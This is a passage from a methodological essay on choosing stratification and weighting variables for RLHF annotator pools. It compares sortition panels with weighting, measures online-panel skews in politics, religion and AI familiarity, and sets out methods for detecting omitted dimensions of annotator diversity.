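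Most groups are likely to accept principles that do well in a public vote. Weighting should matter most where groups disagree, so a test based on widely shared principles may mainly measure general answer quality. The 61.8% win rate measures how often the AI judge rated the panel model as better at following the principles, not how closely either model matches the American public on questions that divide it.

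The judge, GPT-5.2, gave mostly consistent rankings when it ranked the same answers repeatedly, and presentation order made little difference. But these checks don't test whether it interprets a principle as the public meant it, because it could make the same mistake each time.

It also picked the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. That is well below the panel's 61.8% but above the weighted model's 52.0%. If the weighted model's answer was the longer one in about three quarters of cases, length alone could explain nearly all of its lead.

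### Why did two versions of the same objective differ so much?

The panel model and the weighted model ought to be more alike than they are. Sana and colleagues prove that their training objectives are equal on average. If Lᵢ is annotator i's average loss and the panel has k members, the panel's loss is the sum of its members' Lᵢ divided by k. An annotator whose chance of being drawn is πᵢ appears in that sum with probability πᵢ. Over many draws, the average panel loss is therefore

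(1/k) × Σᵢ πᵢ × Lᵢ,

which is exactly the loss of the weighted model, because the chances add up to k.

Both methods target the same population, with the same quotas and the same expected influence for each annotator. Yet against the full pool, the panel model's win rate was nearly 12 points above an even split, while the weighted model's was only two points above. The choice of stratification variables can't explain this difference, since both methods used the same ones.

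Luck is one possible explanation, since the main results come from a single panel and the proof concerns the average over many. On an evenly split question, the share of a 145-person panel that prefers an answer typically differs from the expected value by about four percentage points. Quotas reduce this error somewhat, but a panel could easily happen to include more careful annotators, or people whose tastes match the AI judge's. The published margin of error for the panel's win rate (60.2 to 63.4%) comes from resampling the judge's rankings, so it reflects how much the result depends on the questions but not how it would change with another panel.

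Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat the US subset partly because LEXIMIN keeps people with rare combinations of characteristics from having almost no chance of selection. But this protection applies before the draw. Afterwards, only 145 of the 1,394 people influence the panel model. The weighted model preserves everyone's chance of having influence much better, yet it performed worse than the panel model.

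De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that LEXIMIN's lottery spreads its probabilities over only a few panels, even when a huge number would meet the quotas. This also makes a single draw riskier. Some volunteers can be almost certain to appear together, or almost certain not to. Many different lotteries can also give each person the same chance of selection, so details of the software determine which panels are possible.

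Using data from real assemblies, de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, and checked whether the panels would still meet those quotas by chance. For a fair share of the characteristics, LEXIMIN and similar algorithms had no chance of doing so, because none of the few panels in their lotteries met the removed quotas. If a developer sets no quota for politics, every panel in such a lottery could have the wrong political mix. The alternative de Azevedo and Gölz developed chooses evenly among all panels that meet the remaining quotas, which made it more likely to meet the removed ones too.

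### Small datasets and repeated practice

The amount of training data could also explain the ranking. All four trained models went through the same number of updates, so those with less data saw each comparison more often. The more often a model saw each comparison, the higher it ranked in the table of results, with the panel model first and the US-subset model second. Seeing each comparison ten times as often could make a model follow its annotators' preferences more decisively, whoever those annotators are.

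Sana and colleagues partly addressed this. They found that training had changed the parameters of the panel and US-subset models more than those of the weighted and full-pool models, so they retrained the first two with fewer updates, until the changes were about as large in all four. The order of the models stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the US subset fell only from 0.341 to 0.315.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the panel model won because training had moved it further. But repetition still differed after the change, since the panel model was trained on each comparison about 12 times on average and the full-pool model only twice. A better control would be to pick several groups of 145 annotators at random, without quotas, and train a model on each group's data in the same way. If those models also beat the full-pool model about 62% of the time, the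 quotas don't explain the panel model's advantage.

The comparison between the weighted and full-pool models avoids this problem, because both used all 57,750 comparisons twice. But the weighted model also divided each annotator's influence by the number of comparisons they made, while the full-pool model apparently used every comparison equally. The two-point lead could therefore come from the demographic weights, from the adjustment for the number of comparisons, or from both. Training a model on all annotators with equal total influence, but no demographic weights, would separate the two effects.

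A version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, also tests different panel sizes, different weighting functions and a second preference dataset. It reports that the benefit depends on the dataset. The single panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but weighting becomes more competitive when drawing a panel means discarding much higher-quality data. The panel's large lead on PRISM therefore doesn't reliably predict results on other datasets, and a developer with a small pool of excellent annotators has good reason to prefer weighting.

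Together, the two studies make it plausible that reweighting helps, but the effect of representation itself could be small. The least confounded estimate from real annotators is the weighted model's 52.0%, which still reflects both demographics and workloads.

### An experiment on the variables themselves

The PAIR simulation had only one variable, and the main results of the sortition study come from applying all seven quotas together. Neither study changed the set of variables while holding everything else fixed, so neither shows whether a developer should add religion or drop marital status.

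Researchers could start with PRISM by keeping all 1,394 annotators, recalculating the lottery seven times, leaving out a different quota each time, and training a weighted model on each version. If removing the religion quota made the model worse and removing the marital status quota changed nothing, that would be the first direct evidence on which of these variables matter in training. But PRISM has too few annotators to settle the question, and measuring how close a model is to the population would still be a problem.

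A stronger experiment would begin with several thousand online volunteers from one country. They would all judge answers to the same requests and report a long list of characteristics. The researchers would then calculate several sets of weights for these annotators, using the same method each time:

| Version | The weights match the country on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, but each annotator has equal total influence |
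| 2 | Age and sex |
| 3 | Age, sex, education, region and ethnicity |
| 4 | The same, plus religion |
| 5 | The same, plus political ideology |
| 6 | The same, plus trust in institutions |

Every version would use the same annotators, comparisons and training procedure. Only the weights given to the annotators would change, so there would be no small panel to confound the result.

The order in which researchers add the variables matters too. In Bethlehem's simulated election survey, education corrected more than twice as much once age was in the weights. Because a variable that looks useless by itself may be valuable in combination, researchers should also test each variable alone and remove each one in turn from the full set.

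Weighting on more variables usually makes the weights more uneven, which can change a model even if the variables are irrelevant. To control for this, the researchers could shuffle each set of weights randomly among the annotators and train another model. In the earlier pool of 800 younger and 200 older annotators, shuffling would give the weight of 2.5 to 200 annotators regardless of age. The effective sample size by Kish's formula would still be 640, but older people would have about 20% of the total weight rather than 50%. If the model trained with the real weights matched the population no better than the one trained with shuffled weights, there would be no evidence that matching on age had helped.

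Each comparison also needs repeating with different samples of annotators, so that a few unusual people can't determine the result. Six versions, five of them with a shuffled counterpart, make 11 models, so ten repetitions would mean training 110. That is a lot of training but not unrealistic, since Sana and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single GPU.

### What to compare the models with

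The most expensive part would be measuring what the population prefers, which requires a separate group of people recruited at random, for example from a list of home addresses. These people would judge answers to requests that none of the models had seen in training. For each request, researchers would compare the share of this group that preferred an answer with the share that the trained reward model predicted. They should measure the error on each request as well as on average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they can in the PAIR calibration measure.

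With 100 people judging each pair, chance would typically shift each share by up to about five points. This wouldn't favour any version, because every model would be compared with the same reference group. Members of the group could also compare the finished language models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, which would remove the need for an AI judge.

Existing opinion surveys could provide a cheaper check. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes a method in which a reward model scores each possible answer to a multiple-choice survey question. Researchers convert the scores into percentages and compare them with the percentages of respondents who chose each answer, overall or within a demographic group. This would show whether adding a variable moved the reward model's apparent opinions towards the public's, but not whether the model got better at choosing between chatbot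 replies, which can differ in tone and detail as well as opinion.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used PRISM data and simulated annotators to study how the make-up of a jury affects its decisions. The make-up could matter a great deal, particularly when the jurors' preferences differed, and the voting rule could matter too. An experiment on stratification variables therefore needs to include some requests on which people disagree, and it should keep the voting rule fixed.

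Before training a model, the researchers could use a separate set of annotators to find out which requests divide people by religion, politics or trust. They could then test a specific prediction for each variable. For example, if political weights work by correcting the annotators' political mix, they should bring the model closer to the public on requests that divide liberals from conservatives, and make little difference on requests for recipes. If the weights help equally with both kinds of request, the cause is probably something else.

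If the political weights didn't help at all, the researchers could use the reference group to investigate why. Politics may have little effect on these judgements, in which case conservatives and liberals in the reference group would mostly agree. Or the conservatives who volunteer for annotation may differ from other conservatives, as the Republicans who answered polls in 2020 may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers could check this by comparing the volunteers' judgements with those of reference-group members with the same politics. A gap would suggest that the weights leave out some other characteristic that affects the judgements.

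## Which dimensions do annotator pools leave out, and how can an omission be found?

An experiment on weighting variables can test only the characteristics that someone recorded. When recruiters set quotas only on age, sex and ethnicity, the pool's other characteristics depend on who signs up. Survey researchers have measured some of the resulting skews, mostly in online panels. Many annotators come from the same panels, so these measurements are a reasonable guide, though contracted workers and domain experts may differ from the public in other ways.

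### Where online panels differ from the public

Two comparisons cover most of the characteristics. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt-In Samples* (2023) weights 8,524 American panel members on demographics ranging from education to marital status, then compares them with a 2022 Pew reference survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of American adults from late 2024. One is a "Representative Sample" of 1,510 people from Prolific, which also supplied the annotators for PRISM and HUMAINE. The other is 1,099 people whom the polling company Ipsos matched to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

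| Characteristic | Online sample | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered in the past year | 31.5% (Harris) | 41.0% |
| Democrat | 39.7% (Harris) | 30.0% |
| Protestant | 20.8% (Harris) | 41.5% |
| Uses the internet almost constantly | 57.5% (Harris) | 44.1% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 36% (Prolific) | 22% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% (Prolific) | 29% |
| Works with AI | 31% (Prolific) | 19% |

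The most consistent skew is political. Prolific's respondents averaged 2.83 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), compared with 3.14 for Ipsos's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which used Prolific, also describes its sample as more educated and more liberal than the country's population.

The direction of the skew in civic engagement is less clear. Pew's 2016 samples contained too many people active in public life, but the Harris panels contained too few volunteers. The benchmarks may explain part of this difference. Pew's 41% could be too high, since people who volunteer may also be more willing to answer a survey.

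Panels also skew differently on religion. The Harris panels had about the right share of people without a religion, but only half the share of Protestants in Pew's survey. The answer options may explain some of that gap. A Baptist who identifies simply as Christian might skip "Protestant" and choose "something else", and 22.2% of panelists fell under other religions, compared with 9.1% in Pew's survey. Prolific had too many non-religious people. The 22% for Ipsos leaves out atheists, because the comparison lists only groups above 5%, so the real gap is probably between 9 and 14 points.

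Neither comparison measured social trust. The nearest evidence is a set of Harris questions about people's sense of community, on which the panels missed the benchmarks by 9.8 points on average. Only health behaviour was worse, at 10.3 points.

The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed in their attitudes to AI as well as their experience of it. They gave significantly different answers to 82% of the survey's questions. Prolific's respondents expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. Fewer of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI (57%, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample).

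Members of almost any panel have more experience of paid online tasks than the public, and recruiters often select for even more. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) recruited 197 people on Prolific by ethnicity and age, but also screened them on their approval rating and the number of surveys they had completed. In the United States, Britain and Canada, a survey sample in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) resembled Prolific's active workers on most demographics but had too few workers with under 100 approved submissions.

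Panels may also select members in ways that outsiders can't see. A sales representative told the pollster Gary Langer that one panel had 250,000 members and a million people on its waiting list, and that "13% make it on". In *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), Langer asks what that figure means.

### Which of these differences change judgements?

A skew does harm only if it also changes judgements, and the evidence for that is good for politics and thin for everything else:

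| Dimension | Effect on judgements | Where it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Political outlook | Shown for offensive language, and small for everyday chatbot use | Contested social and political questions |
| Religion | Suspected | Grief, family, sexuality, the end of life |
| Familiarity with AI and attitude to it | Suspected | Warnings, refusals, answers about AI itself |
| Social trust | Suspected | Medical caution, referrals to officials and experts |
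| Civic engagement | Suspected | Advice on voting, protest and community disputes |
| Experience of paid tasks | Suspected | Any request where a quick reader picks the longer or tidier answer |

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these characteristics at once. In the study, 100 annotators from Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100. Liberal, male and more educated annotators gave lower ratings. Annotators who used social media a lot or had more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings. Hardly any annotator pool has quotas for either characteristic. How important religion was to annotators did not predict their ratings.

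These results need caution because the analysis adjusted for some requests being more harmful than others, but not for some annotators rating everything higher. Maurer and colleagues found the same problem in POPQUORN, which had more than twice as many annotators. The small sample also makes the result for religion weak evidence that religion doesn't matter, especially because the annotators judged harm rather than, say, advice to a grieving user.

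*PluriHarms* included eight questions on familiarity with AI, but Li and colleagues merged the answers with measures of empathy, imagination and moral concern, so the published results don't show whether familiarity has an effect of its own. All the personal characteristics together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of them. As with offensive language, such low figures don't rule out large differences between groups.

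### A public vote with four quotas

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the public proposed and voted on rules, and the team trained a model on them. Sana and colleagues later used the same rules as a standard of comparison. The team matched the 1,002 participants to the country on age, gender, income and geography, but could not include race because the company that supplied the participants did not track it.

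A screening question also excluded people with little recent exposure to generative AI. To take part, people had to say that they had discussed it with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted more junk submissions. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023.

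But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed it. Even in late 2024, only 34% of the Ipsos sample said they had ever talked with a friend or relative about robots or AI. The filter may therefore have excluded most of the public, and quotas on age and income could not correct for that. If people who pay little attention to AI want different things from it, the public's rules omit their views.

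The voting itself uncovered a divide that none of the quotas covered. The project used Polis, software that places people on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, so that people who agree with each other are close together. A clustering algorithm then splits the map into groups. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, although the project reports 1,002 participants.)

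Huang and colleagues did not choose rules by overall support. They multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

If 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a rule, overall support is 79%. But the product of the two groups' shares is 0.54, below the cut-off of about 0.72, so the rule fails. The statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups included two opposites, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

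This formula partly protects against a skewed pool because it ignores the size of each group. The same rules would have passed if recruitment had produced 386 people in the first group and 708 in the second. But the formula cannot protect people whom the filter kept out, or a group too small to form its own cluster.

A drawback of this protection is that the finished rules don't cover the questions that divide the groups, so something else in the training determines how the model answers them. In a test based on opinion polls, the model trained on the public's rules matched every political group 2 to 3 points less well than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules. Huang and colleagues think it did worse because it declined to give an opinion more often.

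### Does removing inconsistent annotators remove a viewpoint?

Annotators also differ in how consistently they judge, and developers often treat inconsistency as a defect to remove. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded judgements reflect no settled preference. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In *PluriHarms*, one annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and the harm of a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, annotators' two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

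According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgment on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Both figures look too high.

According to the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues counted flips by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and comparing the majority verdict from the whole pool with that from the more consistent half. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests in *PluriHarms* (11.3%), and for 11 when they used the less consistent half instead. Adding the two gives 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine the changes from both halves. It may also be based on fewer than 150 requests.

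The average ratings of the two halves differ by 13 points, so dropping one half moves the average of the whole pool by only about half as much, 6.6 points.

An effect of that size still matters because the filter discards half of the pool, and the discarded annotators tend to be the more permissive ones. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. The filtered pool could therefore match the population on all of these and still be stricter, and a developer who checked only demographics would miss the difference.

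Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency could produce part of this pattern by itself. They grouped requests by theme, such as harm to children, and compared the spread of each annotator's ratings within a theme with the spread across random sets of requests. But *PluriHarms* deliberately mixes mild and dangerous requests. Someone who gives a parent's question about online safety a 5 and a request for grooming tactics a 95 looks less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. A filter based on this measure may therefore remove people who read each request closely and keep people who react to the topic.

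Repeating items is a fairer test of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgement job would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. Even then, a developer should compare how reliable and unreliable annotators judge the other items before removing anyone. If the two groups differ systematically, removing the unreliable one changes whose views the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

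### Asking questions with known answers

The simplest way to find an omission is to compare annotators' answers with those from a high-quality survey, as Pew did with its volunteers. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much they had heard or read about AI, with the options "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". A developer could ask annotators the same question. If a larger share of them answered "a lot", the pool would have a skew that age and sex quotas had missed.

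The questionnaires' wording and answer options have to match, or the comparison may find a difference between the questionnaires instead of the people, as perhaps happened with Protestants in the Harris panels. This method finds skews only in the characteristics someone asks about, and it doesn't show whether those characteristics affect judgements.

Annotators may also give false answers, especially if their answers determine whether they get paid work. Langer describes an online survey of Orthodox Christians in which more than a quarter of those who said they were Macedonian Orthodox were Black or Hispanic, a result the researchers didn't believe. A quota for a small religious group gives people a reason to claim membership, so the pool can appear to include the group when few of those counted belong to it.

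### Dropping one variable at a time

Once annotators' characteristics are on record, a developer can calculate the weights with and without each one and see whether the results change. The Harris Poll did this with four variables: volunteering, party, religion and internet use. It added each of the 15 possible combinations to the demographic weights and compared the results with more than 50 benchmarks.

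| Questions | Average error, demographics only | Lowest average error | Variables added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.17 points | 3.06 points | Party, internet use |
| Politics | 5.52 | 3.82 | Party, religion, internet use |
| Sense of community | 9.83 | 9.35 | Volunteering |
| Chronic illness | 4.19 | 3.89 | Party |

Party appeared in nearly all of the best combinations. The gains were small outside politics, and are probably a little smaller than they look, because The Harris Poll picked the best of 16 schemes using the same benchmarks it used to measure their success. Adding party, religion and internet use also reduced precision, lowering the effective sample size from 6,589 to 4,714.

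Preference data usually has no benchmark, so this method can show that a result depends on, for example, religion, but not which version of the result is right. It can also miss a variable that matters. If religious annotators in a pool are mostly conservative, dropping religion may change the result little because politics captures nearly the same differences between annotators. The method also cannot test a characteristic that nobody recorded.

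### Recruiting through a second channel

A developer can look for unrecorded characteristics by recruiting a second group of annotators differently and giving both groups the same comparisons. If their judgements still differ after weighting on every recorded characteristic, something else separates them. *Digital technologies and sampling*, from the German research institute GESIS, describes a survey with this design. The survey recruited 1,768 people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and 800 through a random sample of the population, then compared their use of AI and attitudes to it.

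The gap between Prolific and Ipsos shows that this method can reveal little about causes. For each difference in attitudes, Pauketat and colleagues calculated the share they could attribute to differences in characteristics such as age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI. That share was 4.3% for moral concern about AI.

Adjusting for some characteristics would have widened the gap between Prolific and Ipsos. People with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, and Prolific had more of these people, yet its average moral concern was lower than Ipsos's. Giving them less weight would have lowered it further. A developer who corrected for having too many people with high exposure to AI in a pool could make this estimate worse.

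Comparing two recruitment channels also can't reveal people who are missing from both. Ipsos drew its sample from commercial panels, so people who never join panels are absent from both sides of the comparison. Two suppliers may also share members. Langer notes that marketplaces such as PureSpectrum, which Huang and colleagues used, list hundreds of panels but seem to publish no details of how those panels recruit. If the two groups of annotators agree, the developer learns most when one group came from a random sample.

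### Clustering annotators by their judgements

Clustering annotators by their judgements doesn't require a list of characteristics. Collective Constitutional AI used this approach, which also works with preference data if many annotators judge the same pairs. A developer can look for groups that repeatedly choose differently from each other, then ask the members about themselves to learn what separates the groups.

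A clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of people, whether or not they form real groups. To check whether the groups are real, a developer can cluster the annotators on half of the comparisons and see whether the groups still disagree on the other half. Even groups that pass this test may differ in something other than values. In *PluriHarms*, the most obvious groups might be people who tend to give high ratings and people who tend to give low ones. Choices between two answers avoid that problem, but annotators could still divide by whether they prefer long or short answers.

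Clustering's most serious limitation is that it can find only groups that are in the pool. Even if a pool of 500 includes two conservative Protestants, their votes will look like noise.

### Distributional preference learning

The methods described so far require developers to know which judgements came from the same annotator or channel. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, works with anonymous comparisons. It gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, to represent how differently people might value it.

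In the simplest version, the model learns an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, so that Φ(0) is 50%. Training chooses the averages and standard deviations that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

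The model can detect division without data on which annotator made each choice, because a divisive answer's wins and losses depend much less on which rival it faces. Suppose an answer has an average score of 0 and is compared with a weak rival at −2 and a strong one at 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If annotators agree about the answer, so that its standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats the weak rival 99.8% of the time and the strong one 0.2% of the time. If half of them love it and half hate it, and its standard deviation is 4, it beats the weak rival 69% of the time and the strong one 31% of the time.

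For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the division with a measure of explained variance:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average of σ²)

If the average scores of different answers have a variance of 4, and the scores for a single answer have an average variance of 1, then r² is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the share of variation that comes from hidden context.

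They tested the measure on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, where the hidden context was again the annotators' instructions. They also tried a version that describes each answer with probabilities for several fixed scores instead of a bell curve.

| Training data | r², average and standard deviation | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
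| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of judgement lowered r² in both versions, so the measure detected the missing instruction. But the levels depend heavily on the version. A value of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so a developer can infer little from a single dataset's r² without a comparison, such as the r² for one group of annotators alone.

The range of scores can also guide training. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked each answer by the score it should exceed 99% of the time, which is near the bottom of its range. On requests designed to trick a chatbot, the fixed-score model ranked the harmful reply higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. When they ranked by average score instead, the figure was 32%, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking and not from the new kind of model. The same caution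 could handle values poorly, because it would penalise a religious reply to a grieving user if some annotators disliked such replies, even if most people wanted them.

Distributional preference learning has two important limits as a way to detect omissions. It treats careless clicking as hidden context, so a low r² may reflect tired annotators rather than divided ones. More seriously, it measures disagreement within the pool, not how far the pool differs from the population. A pool made up only of people with high trust in institutions might agree about nearly everything and produce a high r², which would fall if low-trust people were recruited. The method is therefore better for finding requests that divide annotators than for certifying that a pool is representative. A developer could take the answers with the widest ranges, show them to annotators whose characteristics are on record, and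 see which annotators take each side.

### How large must an omission be to reverse a result?

Since every method can miss something, it helps to know how large an undetected skew would have to be to change a result. The shortcut for the bias from two groups gives a quick bound. Suppose 54% of a pool prefers an answer, 4 points more than half. An omitted dimension can erase that lead if

imbalance × preference gap ≥ 4 points.

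The imbalance is how far a group is over- or under-represented in the pool, and the preference gap is how far its support for the answer differs from everyone else's. An imbalance of 20 points and a preference gap of 20 points are just enough, because together they shift the pool's support by 4 points (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the 4 points are instead the distance between the two answers, as in 52% against 48%, a shift of 2 points is enough.

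The measured skews of online panels can go straight into this formula:

| Characteristic | Imbalance | Preference gap that would erase a 4-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with an AI | 35 points | 11 points |
| Protestant | 21 points | 19 points |
| No religion | 14 points | 29 points |
| Democrat | 10 points | 41 points |
| Volunteered in the past year | 10 points | 42 points |

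A 41-point gap between Democrats and everyone else is hard to imagine for recipes but possible for abortion. Familiarity with AI needs a gap of only 11 points, and nobody seems to have measured the actual gap, so it is a good candidate for the next test. The figure for its imbalance dates from late 2024, and the imbalance has probably shrunk as more of the public has tried chatbots. A developer could use Pew's 2026 question to help update the comparison.

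No preference gap can exceed 100 points, so the bound also rules out an imbalance of less than 4 points erasing this lead by itself. The same reasoning applies to bots in the pool. Langer cites estimates that AI produced 4.4 to 6% of responses on Prolific. If 6% of the pool were bots and all of them had picked the leading answer, 51% of the real people would still prefer it. The estimate for another panel was 41%, which would be more than enough to reverse the result.

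The calculation should use the imbalance that remains after weighting. It also treats one dimension at a time, but several small omissions can add up. Four omissions that each shift the result by one point in the same direction would erase the lead. The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed by nine points on whether to ban sentient AI.

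## How should the variables be chosen, and by whom?

Online panels differ from the public in more ways than any annotator pool could correct, so a developer has to decide which ones to correct. Survey statistics can settle part of that decision, but the rest depends on whose judgements ought to count.

### Four tests

A good stratification variable is related both to who joins the pool and to the judgements the model will learn from. People report it accurately, and reliable figures exist for the share of the target population in each of its categories.

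Leaving out a variable that fails either of the first two tests causes no bias. But whether a variable predicts people's judgements matters more than whether it predicts who joins the pool. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, point out that weighting on a variable that predicts people's answers can make an estimate more precise as well as less biased. Suppose half of a country is religious, 80% of religious people and 20% of everyone else prefer a religious reply, and both groups join the pool at the same rate. A pool of 1,000 will still contain slightly too many or too few religious people by chance. Poststratification corrects this imbalance and reduces the margin of error from 3.1 percentage points to 2.5, the same improvement the developer would get from recruiting about 560 more annotators.

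A variable that predicts who joins the pool but not how they answer makes the weights uneven without correcting anything. In their 2004 working paper, Little and Vartivarian rank predicting the answers above predicting participation.

Finding the population share can be harder than calculating the weights. In *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020) treat finding it as a separate task because the available figures are often incomplete, noisy and inconsistent with one another.

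Misreporting does less harm if annotators and the people in the benchmark survey misreport in the same way, because the weights are still based on comparable answers. That condition doesn't always hold. Peytchev (2020) describes a survey that collected health information about each selected household member, often from someone else in the home. The reports contained substantial errors, and the errors were correlated with who failed to take part.

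The table applies the four tests to five variables, using the evidence from polls, panels and annotators:

| Variable | Related to joining? | Related to judgements? | Reliable population share? | Accurate reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes for choosing between chatbots, less clearly for offensive language | Yes, from official statistics | Mostly |
| Education | Yes | Depends on the task | Yes, from official statistics | Mostly |
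| Political ideology | Yes | Yes for offensive language, little in everyday chat | From surveys, and it shifts | Fairly, though "moderate" means different things to different people |
| Religion | Yes | Suspected, with little testing | From surveys, and from the census in some countries | Depends on the wording |
| Attitude to AI | Yes | Suspected | From a few surveys, and it may change quickly | Unknown |

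Age is the strongest candidate for stratification, partly because governments collect population data on it. Attitude to AI is more useful for checking the pool than for weighting it, at least until someone tests whether that attitude changes annotators' judgements.

No single list of variables will suit every dataset. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) makes this point about surveys that cover several subjects. A developer could weight comparisons about contested political questions by annotators' ideology and comparisons about everyday tasks by their age. The weighted loss allows this, but someone would first have to sort the requests by topic.

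### The dispute over attitudes

The case for attitudinal variables is that they are close to the values the model is learning. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did.

A population target can be useful without being exact, as long as it is closer to the truth than the pool is. Suppose 40% of a pool are Democrats, the best survey estimate of the national figure is 30%, and the true figure is 33%. Weighting to the survey leaves an error of three points instead of seven. Critics object that nobody knows the right target, because censuses don't count ideology or trust, survey figures vary with the wording, and opinion may move before training begins. A developer who distrusts the survey can train one model with a low target and another with a high one. If the models' answers barely differ, the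 exact target doesn't matter much.

Annotators may also lie about themselves to get work or influence, and weighting can magnify the effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators say they are conservative, 30 of them falsely, in a country that is 35% conservative. Weighting gives those 100 people 35% of the total weight, so the 30 who lied get 10.5% of it, though they are only 3% of the pool. Recruiters can remove much of the incentive to lie by asking about politics only after accepting someone, and by mixing that question in with many others. This works with weighting but not with quotas, because quotas require recruiters to know people's answers before accepting them.

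European law makes some of these questions harder to ask. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies. The prohibition doesn't cover age, sex or education, and it usually doesn't cover opinions about chatbots.

One exception is explicit consent, which suits panel members who can skip a question and still get paid. It suits employees less well, because European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. A panel company could keep the answers itself and send the developer only a weight for each annotator. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since an unusual weight can reveal that someone belongs to a small group.

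The last objection is that weighting annotators by their opinions is circular. If a developer weights annotators by their views on immigration and then trains a model on their choices between answers about immigration, the weights may seem to decide the result in advance. Pollsters do something similar when they weight respondents by how they remember voting, but they take their target from the election result, not from the poll. The method would be circular if the developer took the target from the annotator pool. Views on immigration also don't fully determine how people want a chatbot to discuss it, since someone with firm opinions may still prefer a neutral answer.

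Once developers use an attitude question to weight a pool, they can't also use it to test the weights. They should leave at least one attitude question out of the weighting, then check whether the weighted pool's answers to it match the public's.

These replies seem to justify including political ideology for contested subjects, at least in countries with reliable surveys. They are less convincing for attitude to AI, where an old benchmark could reflect the public's current views less accurately than the pool does.

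### What happens when there are too many cells?

Crossing two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education, five ethnic groups and three political groups gives 480 cells, or about two annotators per cell in a pool of 1,000. Even if every cell were equally common in the population, about 60 would be empty by chance.

Real cells vary greatly in size. Suppose five unrelated characteristics occur in 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 30% of the population. Only 0.015% of people have all five, so a random pool would need about 200,000 members to include 30 of them.

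Existing datasets have this problem too. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) recorded eight characteristics of 589 people who judged how doctors talked to patients, and found 478 different combinations. A toxicity dataset they also used has 17,172 annotators but still fewer than seven per combination.

The simplest solution is to match each variable separately, as raking does. The pool then has to match 18 groups instead of 480 cells, and a group with 5% of the population should have about 50 members. Combinations such as older conservatives can still be overrepresented or underrepresented.

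Pooling, as in MRP, keeps some information about combinations by using data from similar cells to help estimate each one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies the idea to models that can give different users different answers. With K overlapping groups, there could be up to 2^K patterns of membership, and learning separately for each would leave very little data per pattern. The paper's algorithm instead uses each person's comparison to learn about every group that person belongs to.

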